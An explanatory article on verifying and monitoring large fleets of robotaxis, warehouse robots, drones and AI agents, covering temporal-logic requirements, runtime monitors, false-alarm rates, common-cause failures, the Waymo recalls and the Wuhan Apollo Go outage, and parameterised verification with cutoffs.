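# Verifying and monitoring large fleets of robots and AI-controlled systems

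## What a fleet is, and what it means to verify and monitor one

A fleet of robots or AI systems is a large number of machines or programs that run the same or closely related software, usually under one operator. Driverless taxis in American cities, wheeled robots that carry shelves through warehouses, and delivery drones all work in fleets. So do AI software agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task by itself, for instance by running commands on a computer. Verifying a fleet means establishing that it meets the requirements set by its operator or a regulator. Monitoring it means watching it at work for signs that it does not meet them.

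Driverless taxis, or robotaxis, supply most of the public evidence. US law requires vehicle makers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which publishes the reports. Outsiders can read, often day by day, what went wrong in a robotaxi fleet and what the operator did next. Warehouses are closed to the public, and most AI agents work inside companies' own computer systems, so the public learns much less about either. Only some findings about robotaxis carry over to other fleets, because robotaxis work among strangers and can often pull over when in trouble, which a drone in mid-air cannot do.

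### Units, requirements and proofs

A unit is one robot, vehicle, drone or running AI agent. Fifty copies of one AI model working on fifty tasks count as fifty units. A fleet, in the wide sense, is many units that share software or infrastructure and have the same operator or the same design. The best documented fleet belongs to Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet.

Verification establishes, by proof, test or statistics, that a system meets a stated requirement. Proof is the strictest of these methods. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, illustrate how engineers state a requirement for one with a robot that moves around an office building. The building has two offices, a conference room, a storage room and a break room. An engineer first writes a model of the system: the states it can be in,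 the actions that lead from one state to another, and labels for what is true in each state, such as "the robot is in the first office" or "the conference room is busy". A run of the robot is then a sequence of states, and a requirement is a rule that separates acceptable sequences from unacceptable ones. Written in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, the requirement for this robot is:

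□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(busy → ¬C) ∧ ◇B

The square means "always, from now on", the diamond means "at some moment, now or later", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". O₁, O₂, C and B stand for the robot being in the first office, the second office, the conference room and the break room. The formula requires the robot to keep returning to both offices for ever, never to be in the conference room while it is busy, and to visit the break room at least once.

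A technique called model checking then explores every possible run of the model. It either confirms that all runs satisfy the formula or produces a counterexample, a run that breaks it. Another method, falsification, takes less computation but only searches for a counterexample, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

The proof applies to the real robot only as far as the model describes it. If the model leaves out slippery floors, the proof doesn't show how the robot will behave on them. Manganaris and colleagues add that many robots now run on deep neural networks, which are hard to analyse by these methods. For robots in open surroundings, *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues, 2024) calls guarantees of correct behaviour at design time "impractical or even impossible". Operators of such robots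 also have to check them while they work.

### Monitoring while the system runs

Runtime monitoring means checking a system's behaviour against a requirement or norm while the system operates. Caldas and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which developers add code to the robot that records its behaviour as a trace, a finite sequence of observations. A program called a monitor checks the trace against the requirement. An online monitor does this while the robot runs and can switch it into a recovery mode when it breaks a rule. An offline monitor checks stored traces afterwards. Many engineers use "runtime verification" for the same activity.

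A monitor observes only the run that actually happens, up to the present moment, which limits the requirements it can check. In the office building, a monitor can raise an alarm as soon as the robot enters the busy conference room. It can confirm the visit to the break room once the robot has made it, but it can never declare that part of the requirement violated, because the robot may still go. No finite trace can confirm or rule out that the robot will keep returning to both offices forever.

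Engineers avoid this problem by adding deadlines. The rule "Visit each office at least once every thirty minutes" is broken as soon as an office goes more than thirty minutes without a visit. Signal temporal logic extends the notation above with time limits and numerical thresholds. It also defines a measure called robustness, which is how far a run stayed from breaking the rule, or how badly it broke it. If a warehouse robot must always keep at least 0.5 metres from people, the robustness of a run is the smallest recorded distance minus 0.5. A closest approach of 0.8 metres gives 0.3, and one of 0.4 metres gives −0.1. An operator can set an alarm to go off when robustness falls to a small positive value, before the robot breaks the rule.

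Telemetry is the data that units send to the operator about their state and actions. For a drone, Caldas and colleagues list GPS coordinates, attitude (the angle at which the aircraft is flying) and mission status. The operator can use telemetry to look for anomalies, which are departures from an expected pattern of behaviour, whether or not they are faults. A car moving very slowly on a 40-mph road is an anomaly. It may have a broken sensor or be following a funeral procession, and the operator cannot tell which from its speed alone.

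Each monitoring report also has to be tied to a release, which is one version of the software installed on some or all units. Waymo identifies its releases by date. One of its recalls, on file at NHTSA, covers software on 3,067 vehicles, from the driverless release of August 20, 2025 up to, but not including, the November 5, 2025 release. For verification, two cars of the same make running different releases are different systems, so an operator needs to know which release each unit is running. A cryptographic exchange called attestation can prove this.

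### Fleet, swarm and product line

Much of what an operator can do about a fault depends on who owns the units and on how they coordinate.

In a fleet in the narrow sense, one operator holds every copy. Waymo's freeway recall of summer 2026 shows how much access and authority this gives the operator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo identified the 3,871 vehicles with the defect from its own information about each vehicle's capabilities and software. It began installing corrected software on June 16, and by June 29 every vehicle capable of driverless operation had it. Waymo notified no owners or dealers because it owned all the cars.

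A product line consists of copies that other people own. A carmaker that finds the same defect in cars it has sold must notify the owners, and may then have to wait for them to visit a workshop or accept an update. It may need their consent to collect telemetry. It can advise them not to drive, but it usually cannot take the cars off the road itself. Some companies both sell vehicles and operate a fleet. Tesla sells cars to private buyers, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that it also began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of its Cybercabs on September 3, 2026.

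In a swarm, the units coordinate among themselves. The operator gives a swarm of drones a task but doesn't plan their individual paths, and each drone might keep its place by measuring the distance to its nearest neighbours. The operator can also have less access to each drone, since messages may reach a distant drone only through others, and the operator can learn little from one drone's telemetry without that of the drones around it. If a central program assigns a route to every robot in a warehouse, the robots are coordinated but are still a fleet, because the operator can read and change the whole plan in one place.

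AI agents can fit any of the three descriptions, depending on how a company deploys them. An AI developer that runs agents on its own servers can update or stop them all, even when customers set the tasks. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, the copies become a product line whose owners don't have to report back to the developer. Agents that hand work to one another without a central plan behave more like a swarm.

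### The baseline: one unit, one monitor, one person

Oversight of a single unit follows a simple sequence of steps. For example, a driverless car must not drive into water too deep for it. Engineers first restate this requirement in terms that a program can evaluate, such as a limit on the estimated depth of water in the lane ahead. A monitor on the car compares the sensor readings with the limit many times a second. When the estimate exceeds the limit, the monitor sends an alarm to the driving software and, over the mobile network, to a person, who checks the camera images to judge whether the water is a flood or a puddle. If it is a flood, or if no answer arrives in time, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition.

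A minimal risk condition is the stable state that a unit should reach when it cannot continue. A robotaxi typically parks at the roadside, while a drone has to land. Stopping safely matters even more in a vehicle like the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or brake pedal that would let a passenger take over. The equivalent is harder to define for an AI agent, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's files may leave them in a worse state than if it had finished.

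Any step in this chain can fail while the others work. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mph limit. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The failure came between detecting the hazard and stopping for it.

The freeway recall involved a failure at an earlier step. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff respond to requests from the vehicles and do not watch them continuously. If a car does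 not recognise a construction zone, the zone cannot trigger a request, so the staff have nothing to review.

On the same day that one car encountered the flood, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict where and when all 3,791 vehicles in the recall could drive. The single-unit chain has no step for a change across the whole fleet. Four days later, the company's safety board decided on a formal recall.

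### How large fleets are

Waymo had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. By late November the fleet had grown by about half. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported two recalls of 4,488 vehicles each, apparently the entire fleet. The filings in between can't be compared directly because they count different sets of vehicles. The May figure of 3,791 covers driverless cars with the fifth or sixth generation of Waymo's system, whereas the July figure of 3,871 covers only fifth-generation cars capable of driverless freeway driving. The company wants 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Tesla's robotaxi fleet is harder to size. NHTSA estimates that its inquiry covers 1,000 Cybercabs, but only a small number of them had started commercial service in September.

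Warehouse fleets are far larger. Amazon announced in mid-2025 that it had deployed one million robots across more than 300 sites. A jam in one building doesn't affect the others, but a fault in shared software can.

Drone companies tend to publish how many deliveries they have made, but it is hard to tell from that how many aircraft they have to watch at once. In 2024, a single computer controlled more than 10,000 drones in a light show over Shenzhen, China, which gives an idea of what is technically possible. Such a show is much easier to supervise than deliveries over a city because it follows a rehearsed plan in cleared airspace.

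The size of a fleet of AI agents is hard to define, because an operator can start a thousand copies in a minute and shut them down within the hour. A count of agents means little unless it specifies a time. The number running at once, or their total running time, would be a better measure, but AI developers more often publish how many people use their products.

### A running example

The oversight calculations here use an example fleet of 3,000 vehicles, each switched on for 20 hours a day, that together drive 4 million miles a week. The vehicle count and mileage are Waymo's February 2026 figures (the company wrote "over four million miles"), rounded slightly to keep the arithmetic simple. The 20 hours a day is an assumption.

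Together the vehicles are switched on for 60,000 hours a day, or 420,000 hours a week. Each one drives about 1,330 miles a week, or 190 miles a day. That averages only 9.5 miles an hour over a 20-hour day, so the vehicles must stand still for much of that time. Miles and hours are both measures of exposure, the amount of operation over which an analyst counts events, but because of the time spent standing still, a count of faults per hour will mean something different from a count per mile. Waymo also reported more than 400,000 rides a week, roughly 19 per vehicle per day.

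A later figure broadly supports the mileage. According to the headline of El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), from October, the fleet drives 50 million autonomous miles a quarter, or about 3.8 million a week. Waymo had some 4,000 vehicles by then, so each would have averaged about 960 miles a week, well below February's 1,330. The quarterly figure may come from months when the fleet was smaller, or many of the newer cars may not yet have been in full service. At the February rate, a fleet of 20,000 vehicles would drive almost 27 million miles a week.

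## Why oversight that works for one unit may fail for thousands

An operator that has one good monitor and one attentive person for one robotaxi can copy the monitor to 3,000 robotaxis at almost no cost. Four things may go wrong. The number of false alarms grows with the fleet, but each person's shift stays the same length. Events too rare to plan for in one vehicle happen every few weeks somewhere in the fleet. Vehicles with the same software and maps can fail for the same reason, perhaps at the same moment. The servers and networks they all rely on can break down and take many vehicles out of service at once. Each problem is more serious for some fleets than for others, and an operator can do something about all four.

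### False alarms and the people who check them

Suppose the monitor on each vehicle in the example fleet raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours of operation. A person looking after one vehicle that is switched on for 20 hours a day would check about seven false alarms a year. The whole fleet runs for 60,000 hours a day, so it would produce 60 false alarms a day.

Suppose also that a true fault occurs once per 100,000 hours and that the monitor detects 95% of true faults. Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If *f* is the number of true faults per hour, *d* the fraction of them that the monitor detects, and *a* the number of false alarms per hour, then:

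precision = *df* / (*a* + *df*) = 0.0000095 / (0.001 + 0.0000095) ≈ 0.9%

The number of vehicles does not appear in the formula because it multiplies real and false alarms equally. About one alarm in a hundred is real, whether the fleet has one vehicle or 3,000, because false alarms are a hundred times as common as faults. Adding vehicles only increases the number of alarms that people have to handle.

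| | 1 vehicle | 3,000 vehicles | 20,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | one in 50 days | 60 a day | 400 a day |
| True faults | one in 14 years | one in 40 hours | 4 a day |
| True faults that the monitor misses | one in 274 years | one in 33 days | one in 5 days |
| Share of alarms that are real | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Events that occur once in a million hours | one in 137 years | one in 17 days | one in 2.5 days |

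The number of alarms is manageable in itself, because each vehicle earns fares and the operator can hire reviewers in proportion to the fleet. If a person needs ten minutes to check an alarm, the 60 alarms a day from 3,000 vehicles take ten hours, a little more than one shift. At 20,000 vehicles, Waymo's target, the alarms would take 67 hours a day, or between eight and nine shifts. Both work out to twelve seconds of checking per vehicle per day. Staffing even becomes slightly easier with size if alarms arrive independently of one another. The daily count for 3,000 vehicles will then mostly lie between 45 and 75, within a quarter of the average. For 20,000 vehicles it will mostly lie between 360 and 440, within a tenth of the average, so the operator needs fewer spare staff per vehicle.

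The operator can therefore hire more reviewers as the fleet grows. Hiring does less to protect those reviewers from the effects of constant false alarms. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018) warn in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection* that frequent alarms about harmless anomalies overload operators and lower their trust in the robots. A reviewer in the example fleet dismisses about 105 false alarms for every real one. Someone responsible for a single vehicle faces the same odds, but gets only seven alarms a year and has time to treat each one as if it were real.

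An operator under this pressure will be tempted to show reviewers fewer alarms. The most common method, according to Gupta and colleagues, is a threshold that an alarm must pass to stay on the operator's screen, but this can hide a true alarm that occurs only once. Suppose the operator of the example fleet tightens the threshold until one false alarm a day remains, and detection falls from 95% to 60%. About a quarter of the alarms are now real, which is much better for the reviewers, but one fault goes undetected every four days instead of one a month. The owner of a single vehicle, with seven false alarms a year, would have had no reason to make this trade.

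A second automated check can take over part of the reviewers' work. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for a laboratory robot that moves measured amounts of liquid between the small wells of a plate. A simple statistical model scores camera images of each transfer and passes doubtful cases to a larger vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Only the larger model can pause the robot. About 16% of wells reach it, which the team estimates cuts the cost of checking a 96-well plate from $10.33 to $1.63. The filter also misses some real faults. In tests where the robot left part of a dyed liquid in its pipette, the two-stage check caught the fault in three of five trials with each of two dyes, while the larger model caught it in all five when it examined every well. These samples are tiny, but some loss is to be expected whenever a filter decides which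 cases a more accurate model examines.

A large fleet does, however, produce more data for correcting its monitor. At 60 alarms a day, reviewers produce about 1,800 checked examples a month, which engineers can use to correct the monitor on every vehicle. One vehicle would take almost 250 years to supply as many. Gupta and colleagues suggested that a program could use operators' dismissals to learn which alarms to suppress, though in 2018 hardly anyone had tried this with robots.

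### Events too rare to plan for

An event that happens once in a million operating hours will probably never happen to a given vehicle. A test vehicle that runs 7,300 hours in a year has less than a 1% chance of encountering it that year, and a hundred test vehicles together have about an even chance. The example fleet encounters it every 17 days on average. The operator of one vehicle can reasonably leave such an event to the judgement of whoever is on duty, but the fleet's operator needs a procedure for it and will probably discover this only after the fleet is in service.

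By the end of October 2026, vehicles in Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, had driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, according to 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. A mishap that happened once in that distance would happen to a private car driving 15,000 kilometres a year about once in 26,000 years. The fleet has had some unusual mishaps, including one in August 2025 when a car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in the city of Chongqing, though nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

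A fleet is not more dangerous just because it is bigger. If 3,000 private drivers covered the same distance with the same rate of mishaps, they would have just as many, and a passenger's risk on any one trip would be the same. But most of those drivers would have no earlier case to learn from, while a single operator sees about 22 of these once-in-a-million-hours events a year and can study them. Frequent repetition is therefore partly a benefit, at least for events of this kind. Events a hundred times rarer happen about once every four and a half years, often enough for the operator to expect one but too rarely for it to learn much from the last.

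All of these figures take for granted that trouble comes to one vehicle at a time.

### Shared causes of failure

Two hypothetical fleets each have 3,000 vehicles and average three stoppages a day across the whole fleet. In the first, vehicles stop independently of one another, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping on a given day. Between one and six vehicles stop on 92% of days, and more than ten stop on only about one day in nine years, so a recovery team that can fetch ten vehicles a day will nearly always cope.

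On one day in 1,000, all 3,000 vehicles in the linked fleet stop, and on the other days none do. The average is still three stops a day, but the recovery team has nothing to do for almost three years and then has 3,000 vehicles to recover from traffic at once.

An engineer who studied the vehicles one by one could not tell the two fleets apart, because each vehicle in both fleets stops once in 1,000 days on average. The early record would be misleading, because the linked fleet has a 69% chance of having no stoppages in its first year, while the independent fleet will have had about 1,100.

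Reliability engineers call the linked kind a common-cause failure: one cause makes many units fail together. In the 1970s they developed a simple way to calculate with it, the beta-factor model, for backup equipment in nuclear power plants. The model splits the failure rate of a unit, λ, into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the fraction, between 0 and 1, of a unit's failures that come from a common cause. If λ is the unit's total failure rate, failures that strike that unit alone occur at rate (1 − β)λ, and failures that strike every unit in the group together occur at rate βλ.

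If two backup pumps each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and they fail independently, both will fail one time in a million. If β, the share of each pump's failures that come from a cause common to both, is 5%, both will fail about one time in 20,000, which is fifty times as often. Nearly all double failures then come from the shared cause, so making each pump more reliable against its own faults hardly helps.

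For a fleet of *n* vehicles, the model gives *n*(1 − β)λ single stoppages a day and βλ total stoppages a day. The independent fleet has β = 0 and the linked fleet has β = 1. With β at 5%, a fleet of 3,000 would have 2.85 single stoppages a day and a total stoppage every 20,000 days, or 55 years. Because βλ does not depend on *n*, total stoppages are equally frequent in large and small fleets, but each one leaves more vehicles stopped on the road in a larger fleet.

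The model is crude because it allows only for failures of one unit or of all units. Real cases often lie in between, because a shared defect needs a trigger. Thousands of Waymo cars had the freeway defect, but on May 18 construction zones triggered it in only seven of them. When the trigger is local, as it was there, failures are scattered over days and places. When the trigger is also shared, such as a faulty map, a new release or a lost connection to a server, units fail at the same time. Apollo Go had to suspend service in Wuhan, China, over a map fault in August 2024, according to the financial news site FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

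β is also hard to determine. If it is 5%, the example fleet would have to run for decades before its own record provided any evidence about total stoppages. Engineers have to estimate β from what the vehicles share, and they will tend to underestimate it if they have missed a dependency.

But sharing also has a large benefit, because one fix can reach every unit. Waymo had its freeway fix on every driverless car within 13 days, and in April it restricted its whole fleet on the day of the flood incident. If each vehicle had had its own defect, engineers would have had to find and repair thousands. Gupta and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring. Because similar systems fail in similar ways, an operator can group them and watch their common features, which takes less computing and avoids sending people a separate alert for every part.

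For scattered failures, this benefit probably outweighs the harm. Suppose a shared defect causes one incident per million hours in the example fleet. The first incident comes after about 17 days. If the operator recognises the defect at once and takes 13 days to correct it across the fleet, it can expect fewer than one further incident. Among 3,000 private cars whose owners never shared information about incidents, the incidents would continue at the same rate for years.

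The calculation depends on a gap between the first failure and the rest. If the vehicles all fail at once, the operator learns of the defect only after the damage is done. The channel that delivers a fix to every vehicle can also deliver a defective release, so operators try a new release on a small part of the fleet first. A staged release does not protect against a trigger that later affects the whole fleet at once, such as a server failure.

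### Central systems and the Wuhan outage

A fleet's design determines how much it depends on its servers. Gupta and colleagues describe three arrangements. Robots can share the computing among themselves, so that losing one does not harm the others, although a slow robot can delay the rest. They can send everything to a central server, which allows cheaper robots but leaves them unable to work when the signal drops or the server fails. Or each robot can process what it can on board and send the server only intermediate results. Robotaxis are closest to this third arrangement. Their onboard computers do the driving, while companies run routing, navigation and remote assistance on shared cloud systems, according to the business newsletter Tech Brew. If the cloud fails, the consequences depend on what each car does without it.

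The best-known mass failure of a robotaxi fleet may be an example of this. At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, police in Wuhan began to receive reports that Apollo Go cars were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Some had stopped in the fast lane of an expressway, with traffic passing on both sides. Lu Guanggu, a passenger, said in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) that his car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He could open the doors but was afraid to get out, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Online videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

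The number of cars that stopped is uncertain. The police statement didn't include a figure. Reuters traces the widely repeated "at least 100" to a traffic officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. A July commentary on the Phoenix news portal (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a figure of 80 to 100. Since Apollo Go had more than 1,000 vehicles in the city, perhaps a tenth of the local fleet stopped, but the share of cars on the road that evening may have been much higher.

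Early on April 1, the Wuhan traffic police said in a notice that, in their preliminary judgement, a system failure had caused the stoppage. They said that nobody was injured and that the investigation was continuing. The next day, an official at the city's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities were looking for the root cause and would publish their findings.

Baidu gave almost no explanation. It did not answer requests for comment from Reuters or Bloomberg, whose report Insurance Journal published as *Baidu Robotaxis Freeze Mid-Ride in Wuhan, Trap Passengers* (2026). About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, an automated message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue", and a customer service agent told another passenger the same. Customer service also told Wang that operations had resumed, but on April 1 it confirmed to others that Apollo Go had suspended service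 throughout Wuhan.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that when many cars stop at once, the cause is more likely to be a break in communication between the cars and the company's servers than a failure of the driving software. Analysts cited in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said that either a communication fault or a flaw in the algorithms could have made the cars carry out a "safe stop".

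Over the following months the press began to report this inference as fact, though the reports cite no new evidence. The July commentary on Phoenix says the cars lost contact with the cloud, which triggered their minimal-risk stop. In August another item on the same portal, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), referred to a "cloud system failure". FintecDaily used a similar phrase in September, in the same sentence as its complaint that Apollo Go had still not disclosed what triggered the failure or what it had changed since. 虎嗅's account of November 27 gives no cause. By then some districts had had limited service since August, and Apollo Go was running road tests in one of them to prepare for a phased return.

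Some details favour the cloud explanation. Lu reported that his car left the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency call system responded, which suggests that the car could still drive and was waiting for contact. The in-car messages about the network also support this explanation. But a total loss of the servers might have stopped every car in the city, and nobody has published how many kept driving. A defect in the cars' own software, triggered by some shared condition, would also fit the facts. The outage is therefore good evidence that robotaxis can fail together, but weaker evidence that a central system was to blame.

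The Baidu outage also showed that support sized for ordinary days can fail in an emergency. Phoenix reported in August that one passenger pressed the emergency button repeatedly, was cut off each time, and needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. According to Tech Brew, a student told Wired that he had waited 30 minutes for an agent and that help never came. Whether the staff were overwhelmed or the phone system had also failed, passengers lost the cars and the help line on the same evening. China suspended new permits for driverless vehicles after the outage, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026).

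Engineers can build cars that finish the manoeuvre and park on their own when they lose their servers, rather than stopping in the road. China's planned national safety standard for automated driving requires something close to this. 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, reports that the version completed on June 16 allows remote assistance but forbids the driving system to depend on it. If communication becomes unstable, the car must bring itself to safety with its on-board system. The industry ministry had issued a draft for comment in February, before the outage, so the rule should not be read as an official finding about Wuhan. It does show that Chinese regulators think designers can limit a car's dependence on central systems.

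Local fallback solves the problem only if it still works when many cars use it at once. Stopping is a defensible choice for a single car that loses its connection, and other drivers can get round it. But if a hundred cars stop at the same time, they can close a ring road. Zhu thought the cars should have pulled over to the roadside, and the analysts in TechNode suspected that the designers of the safe stop had not considered a large-scale failure. Power failures can have a similar effect, as when a blackout in San Francisco stalled Waymo cars across the city in December 2025.

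Removing central systems altogether would also have drawbacks. Waymo relied on central control to impose restrictions and fixes quickly. A fleet of fully self-sufficient cars would be less likely to stop by accident, but its operator would also find it harder to stop or correct the cars.

### A monitor that scaled without trouble

Some oversight works as well for many units as for one. The AEGIS study tested this directly with simulated copies of its laboratory robot. Each robot had its own two-part monitor. Before a run, a large language model compared the robot's instructions, known as a protocol, with a list of 22 rules, such as taking a fresh pipette tip before touching a control sample. During the run, the image-checking system described above checked for physical faults. The monitors exchanged no information, and nothing in their code referred to a fleet.

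Setty and colleagues gave the same 16 protocols to one robot, then divided them among two, four, eight and sixteen. The monitors reached the right verdict on 15 of the 16 protocols every time. The work took 157.5 seconds with one robot and 20.1 seconds with sixteen, about eight times as fast. The speedup was limited because each protocol needs a call to the language model that lasts eight to ten seconds, and adding robots doesn't shorten the slowest call.

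This is the strongest counterexample to the idea that size by itself undermines oversight. If a requirement concerns one unit, and that unit carries everything needed to check it, an operator can add units without making the check less accurate. The result was also largely predictable, since the same program judged the same 16 protocols in every round. The test could have revealed interference between the copies, such as mixed-up results or monitors slowing one another down until they missed something, but it found none with up to sixteen robots.

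The experiment is relevant to only part of the argument about large fleets. The workload stayed at 16 protocols, one per robot when there were sixteen robots, so adding robots would not be expected to increase the total number of alarms. No person had to respond to the alarms. The score of 15 out of 16 counts correct approvals as well as detected faults, so it is not a detection rate. Monitors that share no information cannot check a requirement that involves several robots, such as never having two robots reach for the same plate.

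Real robots would also differ from one another in ways that the simulated ones did not. On the one physical robot the team used, changes in lighting and camera settings between sessions roughly doubled the statistical model's scores for normal transfers, so the monitor has to recalibrate at the start of each run. Sixteen physical robots would have sixteen cameras and sixteen sets of lighting conditions. Setty and colleagues leave fleets of mixed hardware to future work.

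Identical monitors can also miss the same faults. With water, which is almost invisible in a transparent pipette tip, the two-stage check caught none of five planted faults, and sending every well to the larger model caught one. If a hundred robots handled water with this check, all their monitors would have the same weakness. Asking the same model again did not fix errors of this kind. An earlier design had the model judge each doubtful case three times and took the majority verdict, but the three answers tended to be wrong together, and sometimes the majority was wrong when the third answer was right.

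In a self-driving laboratory, a model uses the robots' results to choose the next experiments, so an undetected fault on one robot can also distort the work of the others. The robots in the scaling test were not linked in this way, but the same language model read the protocols for all sixteen. Setty and colleagues report no trial in which that model became unavailable to all of them at once.

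## Properties of the whole fleet, and how to verify them

Unlike the rules that the laboratory monitors checked, a fleet-level property is a requirement that an operator can state and check only over several units together. One example is "no more than five vehicles block one street". The record of one vehicle may show that it stood in a street from 6:00 to 6:20, but not whether five others stood there too. By contrast, an operator can check "no vehicle runs a red light" on each vehicle separately and combine the results, because the rule holds for a fleet exactly when it holds for each vehicle.

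A requirement is fleet-level if the fleet can meet it on two separate days, yet combining some vehicles' records from one day with other vehicles' records from the other can produce a violation. A ban on running red lights is not fleet-level, because if no vehicle ran a red light on either day, no mixture of the records will contain one. A limit on how many vehicles may block a street at once is fleet-level. Suppose the limit allows three vehicles but not six. If vehicles 1 to 3 blocked a street on Monday, and vehicles 4 to 6 blocked it at the same time on Tuesday, combining Monday's records for the first three with Tuesday's for the other three puts all six in the street at once. A cap on the total power that robots draw from a depot is also fleet-level.

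An operator can sometimes replace a fleet-wide requirement with a stricter rule for each unit. If a depot can supply 1,000 kilowatts to 100 robots, limiting each robot to 10 kilowatts keeps the total within bounds, but no robot can then use capacity that the others leave idle. To prevent blocked streets, the stricter rule would be that no vehicle ever stops in a traffic lane, which no robotaxi could obey.

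Images from the San Francisco blackout showed some Waymo robotaxis blocking others, according to Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. Smith speculates that staff may have to free particular cars before others, which is difficult if the driving software and remote assistance treat each car as independent. This could happen if, for example, car A is waiting for car B to clear a junction, B is waiting for C, and C is waiting for A. Each car is right not to drive into the one ahead, and a check on any one of them would find only a long stop, so detecting the circular wait requires the records of all three.

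### Why a checker cannot try every case

For a fleet, model checking has to cover every combination of the units' states. If each robot has ten states, two robots have 100 joint states and *N* robots have 10^*N*. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) reports that the better checkers can handle about 10^15 states and beyond, which is about fifteen such robots. The example fleet of 3,000 would have 10^3000 states. Better computers hardly help, since a thousandfold increase in capacity adds only three robots.

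A check of 3,000 robots may be too large to complete, and even a completed check would not cover a fleet of 3,001. Parameterised verification avoids both problems by leaving the number of units open and proving a property for every *N* at once. This is sometimes easier than checking one large fleet. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (Horn and Sangnier, 2020) explains that a procedure searching for a violation can then add as many units as it needs to produce the violation.

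### Counting the units in each state

If the robots are identical, all that matters is how many are in each state. Counter abstraction therefore replaces the list of each robot's state with a list of the number of robots in each state. Fifteen robots with ten states each have 10^15 joint states but only about 1.3 million lists of counts. With counts, a checker that can handle 10^15 cases can handle almost 190 such robots.

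The greater benefit is that counts allow a proof for all *N*. Suppose that only one warehouse robot at a time may be in a narrow aisle. Each robot is in one of three states: free (outside, with permission to enter), barred (outside, without permission) or inside. Write (*f*, *b*, *i*) for the number of robots in each. There are two rules:

- Enter: one free robot goes inside, and its broadcast bars every other free robot. If *f* ≥ 1, then (*f*, *b*, *i*) → (0, *b* + *f* − 1, *i* + 1).
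- Leave: one robot comes out and becomes free, and its broadcast frees every barred robot. If *i* ≥ 1, then (*f*, *b*, *i*) → (*f* + *b* + 1, 0, *i* − 1).

All robots start free, at (*N*, 0, 0). The only possible step is Enter, which leads to (0, *N* − 1, 1). No robot is free now, so the only possible step is Leave, which leads back to (*N*, 0, 0). These are the only two reachable cases, so two robots are never inside together, whatever the size of the fleet.

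Most protocols have too many reachable cases to follow forwards like this. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (Esparza, 2014) describes a method that works backwards from the unsafe cases, which in the aisle example are those with *i* ≥ 2. A safe case can lead to one of these in a single step only by Enter, and only if it has *f* ≥ 1 and *i* ≥ 1. The method then looks for cases that could lead to that one. Enter always leaves *f* at 0, and Leave would have to start with two robots inside, which is already unsafe, so the search finds nothing new and stops. The starting case has no robots inside, so it is not among the cases found, and the protocol is safe. Adding robots to a dangerous case leaves it dangerous, so a few smallest cases can stand for infinitely many larger ones, and the search always ends.

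### Cutoffs

Now suppose that a programmer adds a shortcut: when two barred robots meet, both become free. With two robots the protocol is still safe, because while one is inside only one is barred, and it has nobody to meet. With three, the two barred robots can meet, and one of them can then enter the occupied aisle:

(0, 2, 1) → (2, 0, 1) → (0, 1, 2)

Any larger fleet can do the same with three of its robots while the rest stay barred, so fleets of one or two are safe and all larger ones are unsafe. Three is called the cutoff because the result is the same for every fleet of that size or larger. Once engineers have proved a cutoff, they can use an ordinary model checker on sizes up to it to determine whether fleets of any size are safe. Without that proof, a successful test with two robots would have wrongly suggested that larger fleets were safe too.

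Kouvaros and Lomuscio derived cutoffs for a class of identical robots and built the technique into an existing model checker. But Horn and Sangnier note that many systems have no cutoff, even for basic properties. If robots must pair off for a task with none left over, the requirement holds for every even number of robots and fails for every odd number, so there is no cutoff. For units that communicate in pairs, they prove that an algorithm can decide whether a protocol has a cutoff beyond which all units can reach their final state. If one unit is a leader with its own program, however, the worst-case computing time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

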